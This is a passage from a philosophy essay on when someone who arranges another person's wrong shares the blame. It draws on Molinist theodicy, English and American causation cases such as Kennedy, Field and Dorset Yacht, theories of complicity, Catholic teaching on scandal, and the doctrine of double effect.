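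The theodicy also changes what God aims at. Keathley wanted to say that God does not intend sins, but a God who creates the world for the sake of the Atonement needs sins to atone for. Such a God is closer to the gunman in the hospital case than to the one at the mine. He also resembles the manager in version two of the shop case, who needed Sam to steal because she wanted grounds to dismiss him, although God's purpose is far better. Suppose a fire chief who wants to carry out a magnificent rescue gives a night job at a warehouse to a man she knows will burn it down. Even if the rescue is as heroic as she hoped and she risks her life in it, most people would still think she had wronged those inside.

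The philosopher Marilyn McCord Adams made an objection of this kind in *Plantinga on 'Felix Culpa'*, arguing that the theodicy makes people, along with their sins and sufferings, into means to God's cosmic ends. She added that talk of means and ends does not explain how such a God is loving towards them and not abusive. Plantinga could reply that sinners themselves gain from the Atonement, whereas the people in the warehouse gain nothing from the fire. This is a good answer for people who are saved, but a much weaker one for those who are not and for the victims of other people's sins.

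Echavarría attributes the problem to the order of God's reasons. If God wanted the Incarnation first and allowed sin because of it, God had to be certain that people would sin or ensure that they did. Defenders of the theodicy must then explain why God could not have become human without any sin to repair. Echavarría prefers versions in which God creates free people for their own good, they turn away, and God becomes human in response, so that God does not want the sin as a means to anything. But Echavarría thinks these versions require a God who takes some risks, and a God with middle knowledge takes none. A Molinist might still say that God chose this world for other reasons and planned the Incarnation as its remedy, but those reasons would then have to justify the choice.

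Atonement would seem to require only a single sin. Plantinga suggests that a remedy as great as the atonement calls for a great deal of sin and suffering. Even if he is right, this is a reason for a large total, not for any particular sin. It gives God no evident reason to want Peter to deny Jesus three times rather than twice.

### Transworld depravity

In Plantinga's older defence, sin is unavoidable rather than useful, so God's excuse is more like the manager's in version one, that she had nobody else to post. Plantinga says that a possible person suffers from transworld depravity if, in any circumstances that left them free to do right or wrong, they would do wrong at least once. If every person God could create is like this, no feasible world has free people without wrongdoing.

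The excuse would cover the existence of some wrongdoing, but not its amount or severity. Suppose that God can choose between two worlds, each with a million free people. In one, each person tells one small lie in a lifetime. In the other, people also steal and kill. All two million could suffer from transworld depravity, since each does wrong at least once. Their depravity would excuse God for the lies in the milder world, but not for choosing the world with the murders. Nor would it explain Peter's denial, since he might be bound to sin in some way, whatever God did, without being bound to deny Jesus.

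Transworld depravity does not imply that no milder world was feasible. That may be true, but it is a further claim about the counterfactuals of freedom.

Even having no better options would not always be an excuse. Suppose that every Bullet Bill the gun could make would kill somebody. The gunman could truthfully say that he had no harmless bullets, but he should have put the gun away. God could likewise have created nothing. The defence therefore also needs the moral claim that free people are valuable enough to be worth the wrongs they will do. Gale (1990), in *Freedom and the Free Will Defense*, says that the defence has to describe a possible world in which God is morally justified in creating people who freely go wrong.

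Molinists usually assume that the counterfactuals of freedom could have come out in any combination, including universal depravity, in which every possible person goes wrong. Bergmann (2024), who defends Molinism in *Modest Molinism*, says that, as far as he can tell, some combinations may be impossible, and universal depravity may be one of them. If it is, Plantinga's defence fails as it stands, because it requires universal depravity to be possible.

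The defence is also hard to reconcile with the happy fault. Franks and Davis (2018), in *Plantinga's Defence and His Theodicy are Incompatible*, argue that the defence covers Jesus too, because he is human. If universal depravity holds and all the creatures it covers would go wrong, then Jesus would too, and God could not bring about a world with the Incarnation and the Atonement. A Molinist can reply that Plantinga only called universal depravity possible, and that it is in fact false. That would protect the theodicy, but universal depravity could not then excuse God for any actual sin.

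### Better circumstances

The philosopher Jerry Walls compared the two doctrines long before Welty, in "Is Molinism as Bad as Calvinism?" (*Faith and Philosophy*, 1990). Walls was concerned more with what happens to sinners than with who causes their sins. He thought Calvinism bad because its God could save everyone but denies some people the grace they need. The Molinist God seems hardly better if he puts people in circumstances where he knows they will choose evil and be damned. Walls concluded that Molinism was not as bad as Calvinism, but not as good as it could be.

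The difficulty is greatest for people whose fate depends on where God puts them. Suppose Ann would freely turn to God in three of the ten lives God could give her, and God gives her one of the other seven. Nobody forces her to turn away, and she is to blame for doing so. But God had three better options for her, and transworld depravity does not excuse his choice, because someone who would sin at least once in any life could still repent later. According to Pneuma Review's *Jerry Walls*, Walls holds that God does not intend everything he foreknows but is responsible for creating people in their circumstances.

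Walls's solution, as quoted in Pneuma Review, is that God exerts on each person the "optimal amount of influence toward good" that is compatible with freedom. This would remove the disadvantage of being born in the wrong place, so nobody would be lost merely through bad luck. A God who did this would have a much better answer to Ann. But that answer depends on a claim about grace that is not part of Molinism, and people's lives do not look equally favourable from the outside.

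Rusavuk offers a different reply, which he calls Optimistic Molinism. He argues that a perfectly rational God would choose a world in which any improvement to the balance of saved and damned would have undesirable consequences. This would show that God had chosen well overall, but it might not satisfy Ann, because the best overall balance could still include her among the damned when a different plan would have saved her.

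Critics also charge that the Molinist God manipulates people. The philosopher Dean Zimmerman argued from 2009 onwards that someone under another's complete control is not free, though he admitted he could not prove it. In his 2024 reply, Bergmann points out that people in a Molinist world can still refrain from doing what they do. He adds that "manipulation" suggests bad motives and a lack of respect, neither of which a perfect God would have. Parents may sometimes steer their children, and a creator may have more right to steer creatures than parents have. Even a God without middle knowledge would know people's characters and weaknesses far better than any parent or con artist does. Bergmann thinks that such a God would lovingly use this knowledge for people's good, and that critics who believe in a God of this kind therefore have little reason to object to benign control.

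This is persuasive where the control is benign. Zimmerman and Bergmann discuss the man in Luke's gospel who gives up his donkey when the disciples tell him the Lord needs it. Jesus seems to know that he will, and the man does not seem to have been wronged. But Welty's question concerns people whom God steers into sin. Bergmann's parents steer their children for the children's own good. If Ann is lost so that the world as a whole can be better, God is more like a parent who ruins one child's life to help the others, and meaning well would not justify that.

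## Whether a free choice breaks the link between arranger and wrong

Molina held that Peter, not God, determined that his act was a denial. Criminal lawyers use a similar idea to decide who caused a crime. They call a free, informed act by another person an intervening act when it ends an earlier person's causal responsibility for what follows. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the best-known statement of the rule in *Causation in the Law*. They wrote that the "free, deliberate, and informed intervention of a second person" normally relieves the first of criminal responsibility, if the second exploits a situation the first created and the two are not acting together.

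*Causing trouble* (2007), a blog post on a leading English case, quotes the lawyer Glanville Williams on the reasoning behind the rule. Williams says that urging someone to do a thing and telling him he will gain from it may make him much more likely to do it, but do not cause him to do it in the way that putting a kettle on the stove causes the water to boil. The American scholar Sanford Kadish used the same idea in "Complicity, Cause and Blame" (1985) to explain why criminal law needs a separate doctrine for accomplices. If talking a thief into stealing counted as causing the theft, the talker would be guilty as a principal. Since it does not, lawyers needed another way to convict him, so they made his liability depend on the thief's crime.

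Under this rule, Sam alone caused the theft because Sam chose to steal, even though the manager had raised the chance of a theft to 80%.

### The heroin syringe

The leading case is *R v Kennedy (No 2)*. Simon Kennedy lived in the same hostel as Marco Bosque, who told him in September 1996 that he wanted something to make him sleep. Kennedy warned him not to go to sleep permanently, prepared a dose of heroin and handed him a syringe ready for use. Bosque injected himself, gave back the empty syringe and soon stopped breathing. A jury convicted Kennedy of manslaughter. According to the CCRC, the body that reviews possible miscarriages of justice, the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction in 2005, but the House of Lords, then the highest court, overturned it in 2007.

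Supplying the heroin was illegal, but the prosecution had to show that an unlawful act by Kennedy had caused the death. The judges held that Bosque knew what he was doing and could have decided not to inject himself, so the supply had not caused the injection. They also overruled an earlier case in which a man had held a belt round a drug user's arm while the user injected himself. They ruled that a supplier is never guilty of manslaughter when a fully informed and responsible adult injects himself and dies. They allowed for exceptions where the person who acts is young or vulnerable, or acts under duress, by mistake or because of a deception.

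Kennedy could not be an accomplice either, because injecting oneself with heroin was not a crime in Britain and Bosque had therefore committed no offence. But theft is a crime, so the manager could be liable as an accomplice if she helped or encouraged Sam with the necessary state of mind. The rule about intervening acts would protect her only from conviction as the principal.

### A hidden purpose

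Kennedy did not want Bosque to die, and English judges have since had to decide whether the rule still applies when the supplier does want the death. Benjamin Field pretended to love Peter Farquhar, a retired teacher, persuaded him to change his will and secretly drugged him for months. In October 2015 Farquhar died after taking strong whisky and a sedative. Field said that he had left the bottle as a temptation and gone away. The trial judge told the jury that leaving the bottle did not make Field guilty, but that they could find he had caused the death if he had given Farquhar the drink in person, intending to kill him, and Farquhar did not know of that intention. The jury convicted Field of murder in 2019.

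The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction in 2021, comparing Farquhar to a weak swimmer who enters the water because a false friend has promised to rescue him. Different judges of the same court rejected the comparison in *R v. Benjamin Field* (2026). The swimmer goes in because of the promise, but there was no evidence that Farquhar drank because of what he expected Field to do if he got into difficulties. He knew that he was drinking whisky, and Field's secret wish for his death did not make Field's part legally different from Kennedy's. The judges added that if Field had secretly given him the sedative, intending him to drink and die, it would have been a straightforward case of murder, because Farquhar would not have known how dangerous the whisky was. They found the conviction unsafe and ordered a retrial. The Supreme Court unanimously dismissed the prosecution's appeal in December 2026,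 according to Scottish Legal News' *Supreme Court dismisses Crown appeal over causation in Benjamin Field murder case*.

The manager in version two also hides her purpose. By the 2026 judges' reasoning, this does not make Sam's choice uninformed, because he knows whose money it is. He would probably leave the money alone if he knew she was hoping to catch him, but that fact concerns only the risk to himself.

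Version three is harder. If the manager lies that nobody counts the cash, and Sam steals because he believes her, he resembles the swimmer, who also acted on a false assurance of safety. But the swimmer was misinformed about the danger of drowning, which was the harm that followed, while Sam is misinformed about his chances of keeping his job. He knows that the owner will lose money, which is what makes his act a theft. The lie gives him a complaint about his dismissal, but it probably does not make the manager the thief.

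### The officers who went to bed

Civil courts often make people pay for harm that somebody else freely did. A leading English example is the House of Lords' *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co Ltd* (1970). In September 1962, three officers were in charge of trainees from a borstal, an institution for young offenders, on an island in Poole Harbour. The officers had orders to keep the trainees under control but went to bed. Seven trainees escaped, took a yacht and ran it into another, which they then boarded and damaged further. All seven had criminal records, and five had escaped from borstals before. The judges had to decide whether the Home Office could be liable if the second yacht's owners proved these facts.

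The Home Office argued that nobody is liable for a wrong done by another adult who is neither his servant nor acting on his behalf. Lord Reid, one of the judges, replied that the claim concerned the officers' own carelessness, which they knew would probably lead to damage of this kind, rather than responsibility for the trainees' acts.

Lord Reid still had to explain why the trainees' acts did not break the chain of causation. He thought it would not have been enough for those acts to be a foreseeable possibility. Someone who buys a lottery ticket can foresee winning, but nobody would call winning a natural and probable result of buying the ticket. In his view, the intervening act must have been very likely, and if it was, it does not matter whether it was innocent or criminal. He cited an 1889 Scottish case in which a showman had advertised a balloon descent. The balloon came down in a farm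 field, a crowd rushed in and ruined the crops, and the court let the farmers' claim against the showman go ahead.

By this standard, the manager's decision would remain connected to the owner's loss because the chance of theft was 80%, whereas the shopkeeper's 5% would be too low. Later English judges have hesitated to rely on likelihood alone. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), where intruders set fire to an empty cinema, Lord Goff said people generally have no duty to prevent strangers from doing deliberate damage. He treated *Dorset Yacht* as an exception for defendants responsible for controlling the wrongdoer. The manager might fall within that exception, since she decides where Sam works.

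The American Law Institute adopted a similar rule in its Restatements, which set out the common law of the United States. Section 449 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965) covers cases in which the defendant was careless because a third person was likely to act in a certain way. If that person does so, the defendant can still be liable, even if the act is a crime. The *Restatement (Third)* leads to much the same result, because liability depends on whether the harm came from one of the risks that made the defendant's conduct wrongful. A locksmith who leaves a customer's front door open is careless because a thief may walk in, so it would be odd to excuse him because a thief did. Unlike Lord Reid's test, this reasoning does not require the theft to be very likely. Even a small risk can make it careless to leave a door open when closing it takes almost no effort.

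### Why criminal and civil law differ

Finding that someone caused harm has different consequences in criminal and civil law. If a criminal court found that the officers had caused the collision in the same way as the trainees, it would be treating the officers as principals in the trainees' offence. A civil court can connect the officers to the damage without doing this, because it holds them liable for their own carelessness.

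Criminal law also has the doctrine of complicity for people who contribute to another's crime, so it can limit causation strictly without letting every contributor go free. Civil law would lose much of its purpose if it adopted the same limit. A guard hired to keep thieves out could never be liable for a theft, because the thief would always have chosen freely.

The difference between compensation and punishment is also a reason for having two rules. A yacht's owners need somebody who can pay for the repairs, and a court can make the Home Office pay without labelling anyone a criminal. A manslaughter conviction labels someone a criminal, which is a reason to reserve it for people whose own acts did the harm. This difference does not settle whether Kennedy's syringe actually contributed to Bosque's death. In *Kennedy*, the judges acknowledged that causation is not a single concept that applies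 in the same way in every context.

### Measuring the manager's contribution

Lord Reid's test concerns how likely the wrong was after the defendant's act. To see what an arranger added, one must also know how likely it was without her. A simple measure is the difference between the two:

Contribution = probability of the wrong if she places the person there − probability if she does not

For the unwatched till, this difference is 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75. In a hundred such postings, the manager should expect 80 thefts instead of 5. The difference measures how much her decision raises the chance of theft when she makes it, whereas the fifteen-in-sixteen chance calculated earlier applies only once the money has gone.

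Both probabilities must be about what Sam would do if she put him in each place. We may not be able to tell this from past records. If managers tend to give the till to people they already distrust, thefts may be common there because of who works at it, and moving an honest employee to it might change very little.

For a God with middle knowledge, each probability in the subtraction would be either 1 or 0. If Peter would deny Jesus in the courtyard but would not if God kept him at home, God's contribution is 1, the highest possible.

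The measure is misleading when the wrong would have happened anyway. Suppose there was a 95% chance that, if the manager had not put Sam at the till, her deputy would have done so. The chance of a theft without her decision is then (0.95 × 0.80) + (0.05 × 0.05) = 0.7625, and her contribution falls from 0.75 to 0.0375, even though she made the same decision for the same reason. If the deputy had been certain to step in, the manager's contribution would be zero, even though she put Sam there.

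Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, discusses an arms dealer who makes the same excuse, that a competitor would have sold the weapons if he had not. Gardner replies that the dealer has added his own sale and subtracted his competitor's, and that these do not simply cancel out, because he answers for his own sales in a way that he does not answer for other people's. He could use the competitor's sale to justify his own only if he had made his to prevent it, which he did not. Similarly, the manager could cite her deputy's plans only if she had posted Sam to prevent them.

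The measure also misleads when an arranger moves a wrong from one victim to another. Suppose Sam has an 80% chance of stealing from whichever till he works at, and the manager sends him from her own shop to a charity's stall next door. The overall chance of a theft stays at 80%, so her contribution by this measure is zero. But the charity's risk has risen from zero to 80%, and the equal fall in the shop's risk does not help the charity.

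Calculating the difference separately for each victim corrects the arithmetic but does not settle whether the arranger did wrong. Few people would blame a householder whose strong lock leads a burglar to choose the house next door. But people would blame her if she told the burglar that the neighbours were on holiday, even if this raised the neighbours' risk by the same amount.

### Whether every accomplice causes something

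Gardner thinks that one person can cause another's free act. If someone pays a hitman who then kills the payer's enemy, the killing is a consequence of the payment. The hitman could have changed his mind, but Gardner sees no causal difference between that and a change in the wind after someone has thrown a ball. He defines killing as causing a death other than through somebody else's killing, so only the hitman kills. Accomplices and principals both make causal contributions, but an accomplice contributes through a principal. Gardner can therefore keep Williams's distinction between the two without saying that free choices interrupt causation in general.

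The legal philosopher Michael Moore objects that there is only one kind of causing, which comes in degrees. If someone who pays a hitman causes him to cause a death, Moore argues, then the payer causes the death. Gardner (2008), in *Moore on Complicity and Causality*, accepts that the payer contributes to the death, but not that he does so in the same way as the hitman. Moore suspects that anyone who draws this line must be treating human choices as partly exempt from the laws of nature. Gardner denies this. He thinks that people who act for reasons can influence one another in more ways than planets or electrons can, so experiments on simpler things may not reveal every kind of causal contribution.

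Help that the wrongdoer did not need is a difficulty for Gardner's view. For example, a burglar might break in with borrowed tools when he would have got in without them. Gardner says that the lender is still an accomplice, because the tools actually helped. If they had not helped, the lender would only have tried to be an accomplice.

Christopher Kutz takes the opposite view in *Complicity* (2000). He argues that people can be accountable for what a group does because they intentionally took part in it, even if their own part made no difference. One of his examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that the city would still have burned if any one of them had been absent, yet Kutz holds each crewman accountable because the crewman meant to do his share of a joint attack.

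Gardner could reply that each crew's bombs did some of the damage, just as the borrowed tools did some of the work. Kutz's view is stronger for participants who have no effect, such as a lookout who stands guard when nobody passes and whose companions would have gone ahead without him. Most people would think the lookout took part in the burglary rather than merely trying to.

The manager's position is almost the reverse. She makes a large difference to whether Sam steals, which on Gardner's account is an obvious reason to hold her accountable for the theft. Kutz's principle gives no such reason, because she and Sam have no joint plan and he does not know that she is involved.

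### Blame for another person's act

Gardner holds that an arranger is responsible for her contribution to another person's act, but Blomberg argues that she can be responsible for the act itself. He compares two cases, each with an 80% chance that Mouzone is killed. In the first, Stringer tells Omar who murdered his beloved, and Omar kills Mouzone. In the second, Stringer shoots at Mouzone himself. Either way, Stringer directly controls only a small movement, of his lips and tongue or of his trigger finger, and not what happens afterward. He also intends and foresees the death in both cases, and his movement leads to it in roughly the way he expected. Blomberg concludes that Stringer is equally to blame for the killing in each case. He can still agree with Gardner that Omar is the only killer in the first, because his argument does not require that Stringer killed Mouzone.

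Defenders of the rule about intervening acts may object that nothing Stringer says can cause Omar's free choice. Blomberg replies that if Stringer poisons Mouzone's food and only Omar has the antidote, Stringer can still cause the death even though Omar decides whether the poison kills. So a person can cause an effect that depends on someone else's choice. But the two cases may not be alike, because the poison will kill Mouzone unless Omar acts, while Stringer's words have no effect if Omar does nothing.

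Other philosophers point out that people, unlike bullets, respond to new information. Omar might give up if he saw a police car outside Mouzone's house, so Stringer's plan could fail in many more ways than a shot could. Blomberg replies that blame depends on whether the arranger can foresee the result, not on how easily things could have gone differently. A murderer who used an absurdly long and delicate contraption would be no less to blame if he could tell that it would work.

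Blomberg also tests the legal rule by changing what Stringer says. If Stringer fabricates evidence that Mouzone murdered Omar's beloved, an American court could convict him of instigating murder, and a German court could convict him as "the perpetrator behind the perpetrator". If Stringer tells the truth, no legal system Blomberg knows of would hold him liable, although his aim and foresight are the same. Blomberg thinks Stringer is equally to blame morally for the killing in both cases.

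He accepts that the law may have a practical reason to distinguish the cases. Courts judge from outside and after the event, so they often can't easily tell what somebody foresaw, and a lie or an order is evidence of both foresight and ill will. This reason is weaker when the arranger has written down her prediction, for example if the manager had recorded the 80% figure in Sam's file.

Blomberg's argument rests on a principle adapted from the philosopher Carolina Sartorio. Under her principle, a person who is responsible for an act is also responsible for an outcome it causes, provided she foresaw that outcome. Blomberg added that she must also intend it. By Sartorio's principle, if the manager's decision caused the theft, the manager is responsible for it even in version one, where she would be glad if Sam left the money alone. She might not be to blame for it, however.

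## Intending another's wrong and merely foreseeing it

The manager raises the chance of a theft by the same amount in versions one and two. If she is more to blame in version two, it must be because she wants Sam to steal and does not merely expect it. Catholic theologians have long discussed this difference under the heading of scandal, by which they mean leading another person into sin.

The word "scandal" comes from the Greek *skandalon*, an obstacle that someone may trip over. Thomas Aquinas, writing in the thirteenth century, defined scandal in *The Summa Theologica* (1947 edition) as "something less rightly done or said, that occasions another's spiritual downfall". He chose "occasions" over "causes" because he thought that only a person's own will is enough to make that person sin. This resembles the legal rule about intervening acts, but Aquinas still considered it a sin to tempt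 someone, even if that person refuses. On his view, the manager does wrong if she coaxes Sam, even if he ignores her and no money goes missing.

### Three ways to occasion a sin

Aquinas distinguishes three cases. In the first, a person says or does something bad in order to lead another into sin. In the second, he does not intend this, but does something that by its nature tends to lead others into sin, such as sinning in public. In the third, he acts rightly, but someone ill-disposed takes this as an occasion to sin, as when a good deed makes a spiteful neighbour envious. Aquinas blames the person in the first two cases but not in the third.

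The manager's coaxing in version three is clearly of the first kind. Version two is harder to classify. Aquinas says that a hidden wish cannot be scandal, because it puts no obstacle in anyone's way. Here the wish is hidden, since Sam sees only an ordinary shift on the rota. But Aquinas also holds that a person's aim determines what kind of act she performs. On that view, giving Sam the shift so that he will steal is a different act from giving it to him so that he will serve customers, and the first may be bad even though both look the same on the rota.

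None of the three versions is a case of merely foreseeing another's wrong. The manager would merely foresee Sam's wrong if she helped herself to a few notes in front of him, not caring whether he copied her.

Version one looks like acting rightly, since there is nothing wrong with asking an employee to work at a till. But the manager is not quite like the person whose good deed provokes envy, because she has an 80% estimate for Sam in particular. The Catholic philosopher Germain Grisez says in *Living a Christian Life* that an otherwise acceptable act becomes wrong if the person doing it can foresee that it will probably lead another to sin and has no adequate reason to go ahead. His example comes from Paul's first letter to the Corinthians. Some early Christians served their guests meat that had been sacrificed to idols. The meat was harmless, but some guests believed that eating it was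 wrong and would go against their consciences by eating it.

The manager's purpose may also affect which wrong she answers for. Achille Vander Heeren, in the Catholic Encyclopedia's *Scandal* (1912), says that someone who intends another's sin offends against the virtue that the sin violates, as well as against charity, the love people owe their neighbours. The manager in version two would then be guilty of injustice to the owner, as a thief is. If she merely foresaw the theft and had no adequate reason for the posting, Vander Heeren thinks she would offend only against charity. Alphonsus Liguori, an eighteenth-century authority on moral theology, thought she would offend against justice as well. Vander Heeren objects that anyone who indirectly led another to commit an injustice would then have to compensate the victim, which he says nobody maintains. English judges have since moved closer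 to that position in cases such as *Dorset Yacht*.

### Double effect

The doctrine of double effect deals more generally with acts that have both a good effect and a bad one. Its defenders usually trace it to what Aquinas says about killing in self-defence. In its standard form, a person may do something that she knows will have a bad effect if she meets four conditions:

1. The act is good in itself, or at least not wrong.
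2. She aims at the good effect and not at the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
4. She has a serious enough reason to accept the bad effect.

The bad effect can be another person's sin. In *Christian Moral Principles*, Grisez says that people are in principle responsible for what they foresee others doing in the same way as for other foreseen consequences. For example, someone who teases an irritable man can expect him to react violently. In *Moral and Pastoral Theology* (1943), the Jesuit Henry Davis says that we may "sometimes permit, though never desire, the sin of another" if the main effect of our action is good. He uses "permit" for both acts that lead to a sin and failures to prevent one. He argues that life would be impossible if people always had to prevent each other's sins.

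Version two fails the second and third conditions because the manager wants the theft as grounds for dismissing Sam. Version one meets the first three, since she wants to sell things and the theft does not help her do so. The fourth is less certain. Grisez says that whether a reason is adequate depends on how likely and how serious the sin is, how likely the person would be to commit it anyway, whether there is a good alternative, and what would be lost by holding back. Here Sam is 80% likely to steal, against 5% at another post, and the theft would be fairly small. If the manager holds back, the shop loses a day's sales. But she might be able to reduce the risk by telling Sam that she will count the cash at closing time. If she could easily do this and doesn't, she is at fault even in version one.

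### Would the plan fail without the wrong?

The third condition matters most for arrangers. One way to apply it is to ask whether the arranger's plan would fail if the other person did not commit the wrong. If it would, the wrong is a means to her end, and she intends it. The legal philosopher Antony Duff proposed a similar "test of failure" for intention in criminal law.

If Sam is honest all day in version one, the manager sells her goods and keeps all the takings, so her plan goes better than she expected. If he is honest in version two, she does not get what she posted him there for.

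Davis allows a person to call a witness in court while knowing that the witness will lie, if the matter is serious, because the witness could tell the truth and ought to. The person who calls the witness is an arranger, but he needs only testimony, and his plan does not fail if the testimony is true. A lawyer who called the same witness in order to catch him lying and discredit him would need the lie, because an honest answer would ruin the lawyer's plan.

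The test concerns the plan the arranger adopted, not whether she could have reached her goal another way. In version two, the manager might have been able to dismiss Sam for lateness instead, but the theft is still her means because her plan relies on it.

The test does not ask whether the arranger would have gone ahead without the wrong. The philosopher Frances Kamm imagines a host who wants to give a party so that she and her friends can have fun, but who would not give it if she had to clean up alone. She goes ahead because she knows that her guests will feel indebted to her and help. She does not give the party to make them feel indebted, and if they all go home without helping, they will still have had fun. In the same way, perhaps God made Peter an apostle so that he would lead the church, but would not have done so unless Peter's denial was going to cure him of pride. The denial would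 then be a condition of God's choice but not its purpose. But the more the plan relies on the denial to keep Peter fit to lead, the more the denial looks like part of the plan.

Judas is a harder case for defenders of God. According to Matthew's gospel, the chief priests wanted to arrest Jesus quietly because they feared a riot. Judas agreed to hand him over for thirty pieces of silver and led an armed crowd to him at night. Many Christians believe that God planned Jesus's death. If God also planned for the arrest to happen this way, the betrayal was a means, because the plan would have failed that night had Judas stayed loyal. The priests might have found Jesus without Judas, but that would have been a different means to the arrest.

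Elsewhere in the *Summa*, Aquinas says that God gave Jesus up to death out of love, while Judas betrayed him out of greed. Their motives differ, but someone with a loving motive can still use another person's wrong as a means.

It helps more to describe God's plan differently. Grisez cites Jesus as an example of someone who rightly went on doing good although wicked people would respond by sinning. If God sent Jesus to teach people and call them to repent, the mission would have gone better had Judas been loyal and the priests listened, and the betrayal would be a side effect. But this is hard to reconcile with the belief that Jesus came to die, and harder still with the happy fault theodicy, in which God needs sins to atone for.

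Whether police running a sting intend the wrong or merely foresee it depends on what they want. Suppose an undercover officer offers an official a bribe. If she wants a conviction, her plan fails when he refuses. If she wants to know whether he is honest, a refusal is as useful to her as an acceptance. Under Grisez's principles the offer is wrong in both cases, because he thinks it is always wrong to ask someone to commit a sin that he would not otherwise commit, even if he was already prepared to commit it. So an arranger whose plan does not depend on the other person's wrongdoing can still do wrong.

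Grisez accepts traps that merely allow wrongdoing, such as plainclothes police and unmarked police cars. He says the people who set them "can consistently will that nobody do wrong". That may not be true of a patrol that has to make ten arrests by the end of the month, though it is true of one that wants safe roads.

### Coins left out for a servant

Davis considers a householder who suspects a servant of stealing and leaves out marked coins to test him. He admits that this may seem "partly dishonourable", but argues that people may do for themselves what they may ask a detective to do. Davis requires that the householder really suspect the servant and use such methods only when he needs them to protect himself.

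Davis starts from the principle that people do not always have to remove an occasion of sin from someone else's path. This covers a householder who leaves his purse in its usual place on the hall table, but it less clearly covers one who puts out coins, since he adds a temptation. In Grisez's version, employers who suspect theft add no temptation, because they secretly mark things that their staff are already likely to steal. Davis's householder has to rely on his need to protect himself and on the innocence of his purpose.

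His purpose is innocent if he wants to find out whether the servant can be trusted, because he learns something whether or not the coins disappear. But if he has already decided to get rid of the servant and wants only the proof, he needs a theft, as the manager does in version two.

These two householders might put out the same coins on the same table. If the coins are still there the next morning, the householder who was testing the servant should suspect him less, while the one who wanted to catch him is likely to put the coins out again. Repeating a trap until it works is not a test. If Sam had an 80% chance of stealing each day, whatever he had done on the days before, the chance that he would steal at least once in three days would be 1 − 0.2³, or about 99%.

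### "I intended only the opportunity"

The manager in version two must have been aiming at more than giving Sam an opportunity to steal, because she would have had no grounds for dismissing him if he had not taken it. She might still say that she intended only to give him the opportunity, and that stealing was his idea. An arranger can always try to describe her aim more innocently in this way.

In 1679 Pope Innocent XI condemned a similar excuse, the opinion that a servant who knowingly helps his master climb through a window to rape a woman commits no mortal sin if he does it for fear of serious harm to himself. In "War and Murder" (1961), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe wrote that she thought this kind of reasoning relied on a false picture of intention as a little speech people make to themselves to decide what they mean to be doing. If Anscombe is right, the manager cannot change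 why she posted Sam by telling herself a different story.

The manager might offer a subtler excuse, admitting that she needed Sam to take the money but denying that she needed him to do anything wrong. Philippa Foot gave an extreme example of this kind of excuse in 1967. She imagined a party of cavers whose only way out is blocked by a fat man stuck in the entrance. They blow him up with dynamite and then explain that they did not want to kill him, only to blow him into small pieces. If we accept their explanation, we must also accept that hardly anyone ever intends to do harm.

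This excuse suits some arrangers better than others. Stringer wants Mouzone dead and would be just as satisfied if Omar killed him by accident, so he can say that he did not need Omar to do wrong. The manager cannot say this, because she needs Sam to be dishonest. If he had swept the cash into his bag by mistake, she would have no fair grounds for dismissing him. Anyone who sets a trap to expose or punish a wrongdoer is in the same position. A God who needed only Jesus's death would be more like Stringer, because somebody who honestly mistook Jesus for a criminal could have handed him over. This gives some support to Keathley's claim that God does not share the sinner's intention, but the same excuse does not make Stringer innocent.

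Warren Quinn's 1989 account suggests why Stringer's excuse fails. Quinn objects to deliberately involving people in something that harms them in order to get what one wants through their involvement, whether or not one wants the harm itself. Foot's cavers get out by doing something to the fat man, so saying that his death was no use to them does not excuse them. Stringer likewise gets what he wants through Omar. If becoming a murderer is bad for Omar, then Stringer has wronged him as well as Mouzone.

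### Whether purpose matters

Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, deny that the arranger's purpose affects whether she acts rightly. If Sam would take £200, posting him at the till raises the expected loss from £10 to £160, whatever the manager's purpose. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, proposed that in strict moral discussion we should treat people as intending every consequence they foresee as certain or probable. By that standard, the manager would intend the theft in all three versions.

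Defenders of double effect agree that foreseen losses count, since the fourth condition requires a serious enough reason for accepting them. They disagree with consequentialists about cases where using a wrong would do more good than harm. Suppose the manager will dismiss Sam if he steals, and dismissing him will save the shop £1,000 in later thefts. Posting him at the till raises the chance of a theft by 0.75, which adds £150 to the expected loss now and £750 to the expected savings. A consequentialist should approve, unless the harm to Sam outweighs the £600 net gain. The doctrine of double effect forbids the plan however large the savings.

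One reply to consequentialists is that purposes affect what people do next. If a customer offers to keep an eye on the till, the manager in version one will thank her, while the manager in version two will need an excuse to send her away. If Sam hesitates, the manager in version two also has a reason to coax him, which would turn version two into version three. Consequentialists can accept that such purposes are dangerous, but this gives them no objection to a manager who posts Sam once and does nothing more.

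In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel made the stronger claim that someone who aims at evil, even as a means, lets evil guide her actions when it ought to repel her. This explains what is wrong with the manager's plan even if she never has to coax Sam or send anybody away. A consequentialist will answer that she should be guided by the total amount of evil, which a well-chosen trap might reduce. The two sides disagree about whether a person may try to bring about one wrong to prevent several others, and the numbers in the example cannot settle that.

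T. M. Scanlon, who is not a consequentialist, argued in *Moral Dimensions* (2008) that a person's purpose does not usually determine whether an act is permissible, but does affect how much others may blame her for it. The flooded pharmacy case supports his view. Suppose the manager puts Sam on the only open till so that people can buy their insulin, but also hopes he will steal and give her an excuse to sack him. It would be absurd to tell her to close the shop because of that hope. Defenders of double effect can reply that supplying the insulin justifies opening the shop, and the theft is not her means of supplying it. On either view she may put Sam on the till, but he has more reason to resent her than if she had been sorry to put him there.

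## When help given with knowledge becomes complicity

Criminal courts have to tell juries which helpers to convict, so they cannot leave the importance of purpose as unsettled as philosophers do. In English and American law, an accomplice must have helped or encouraged the crime with a guilty state of mind. Her liability also derives from the principal's crime, so if Sam serves customers honestly all day, the manager is not an accomplice to theft, however much she hoped Sam would steal.

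Bazargan-Forward contrasts complicity with vicarious liability, in which someone who did nothing wrong is liable for another person's conduct because of a formal relationship, as a parent may be for a child's. An accomplice is liable for the crime because of her own intentional act. There is no separate crime called complicity, so a prosecutor would charge the manager with Sam's theft. Sam is not anyone's instrument, but if the manager had used a machine instead of him, she would be a thief in her own right. In Capps's example, Peter programs a drone to take Violet's wallet and commits that theft himself, with the drone as his instrument.

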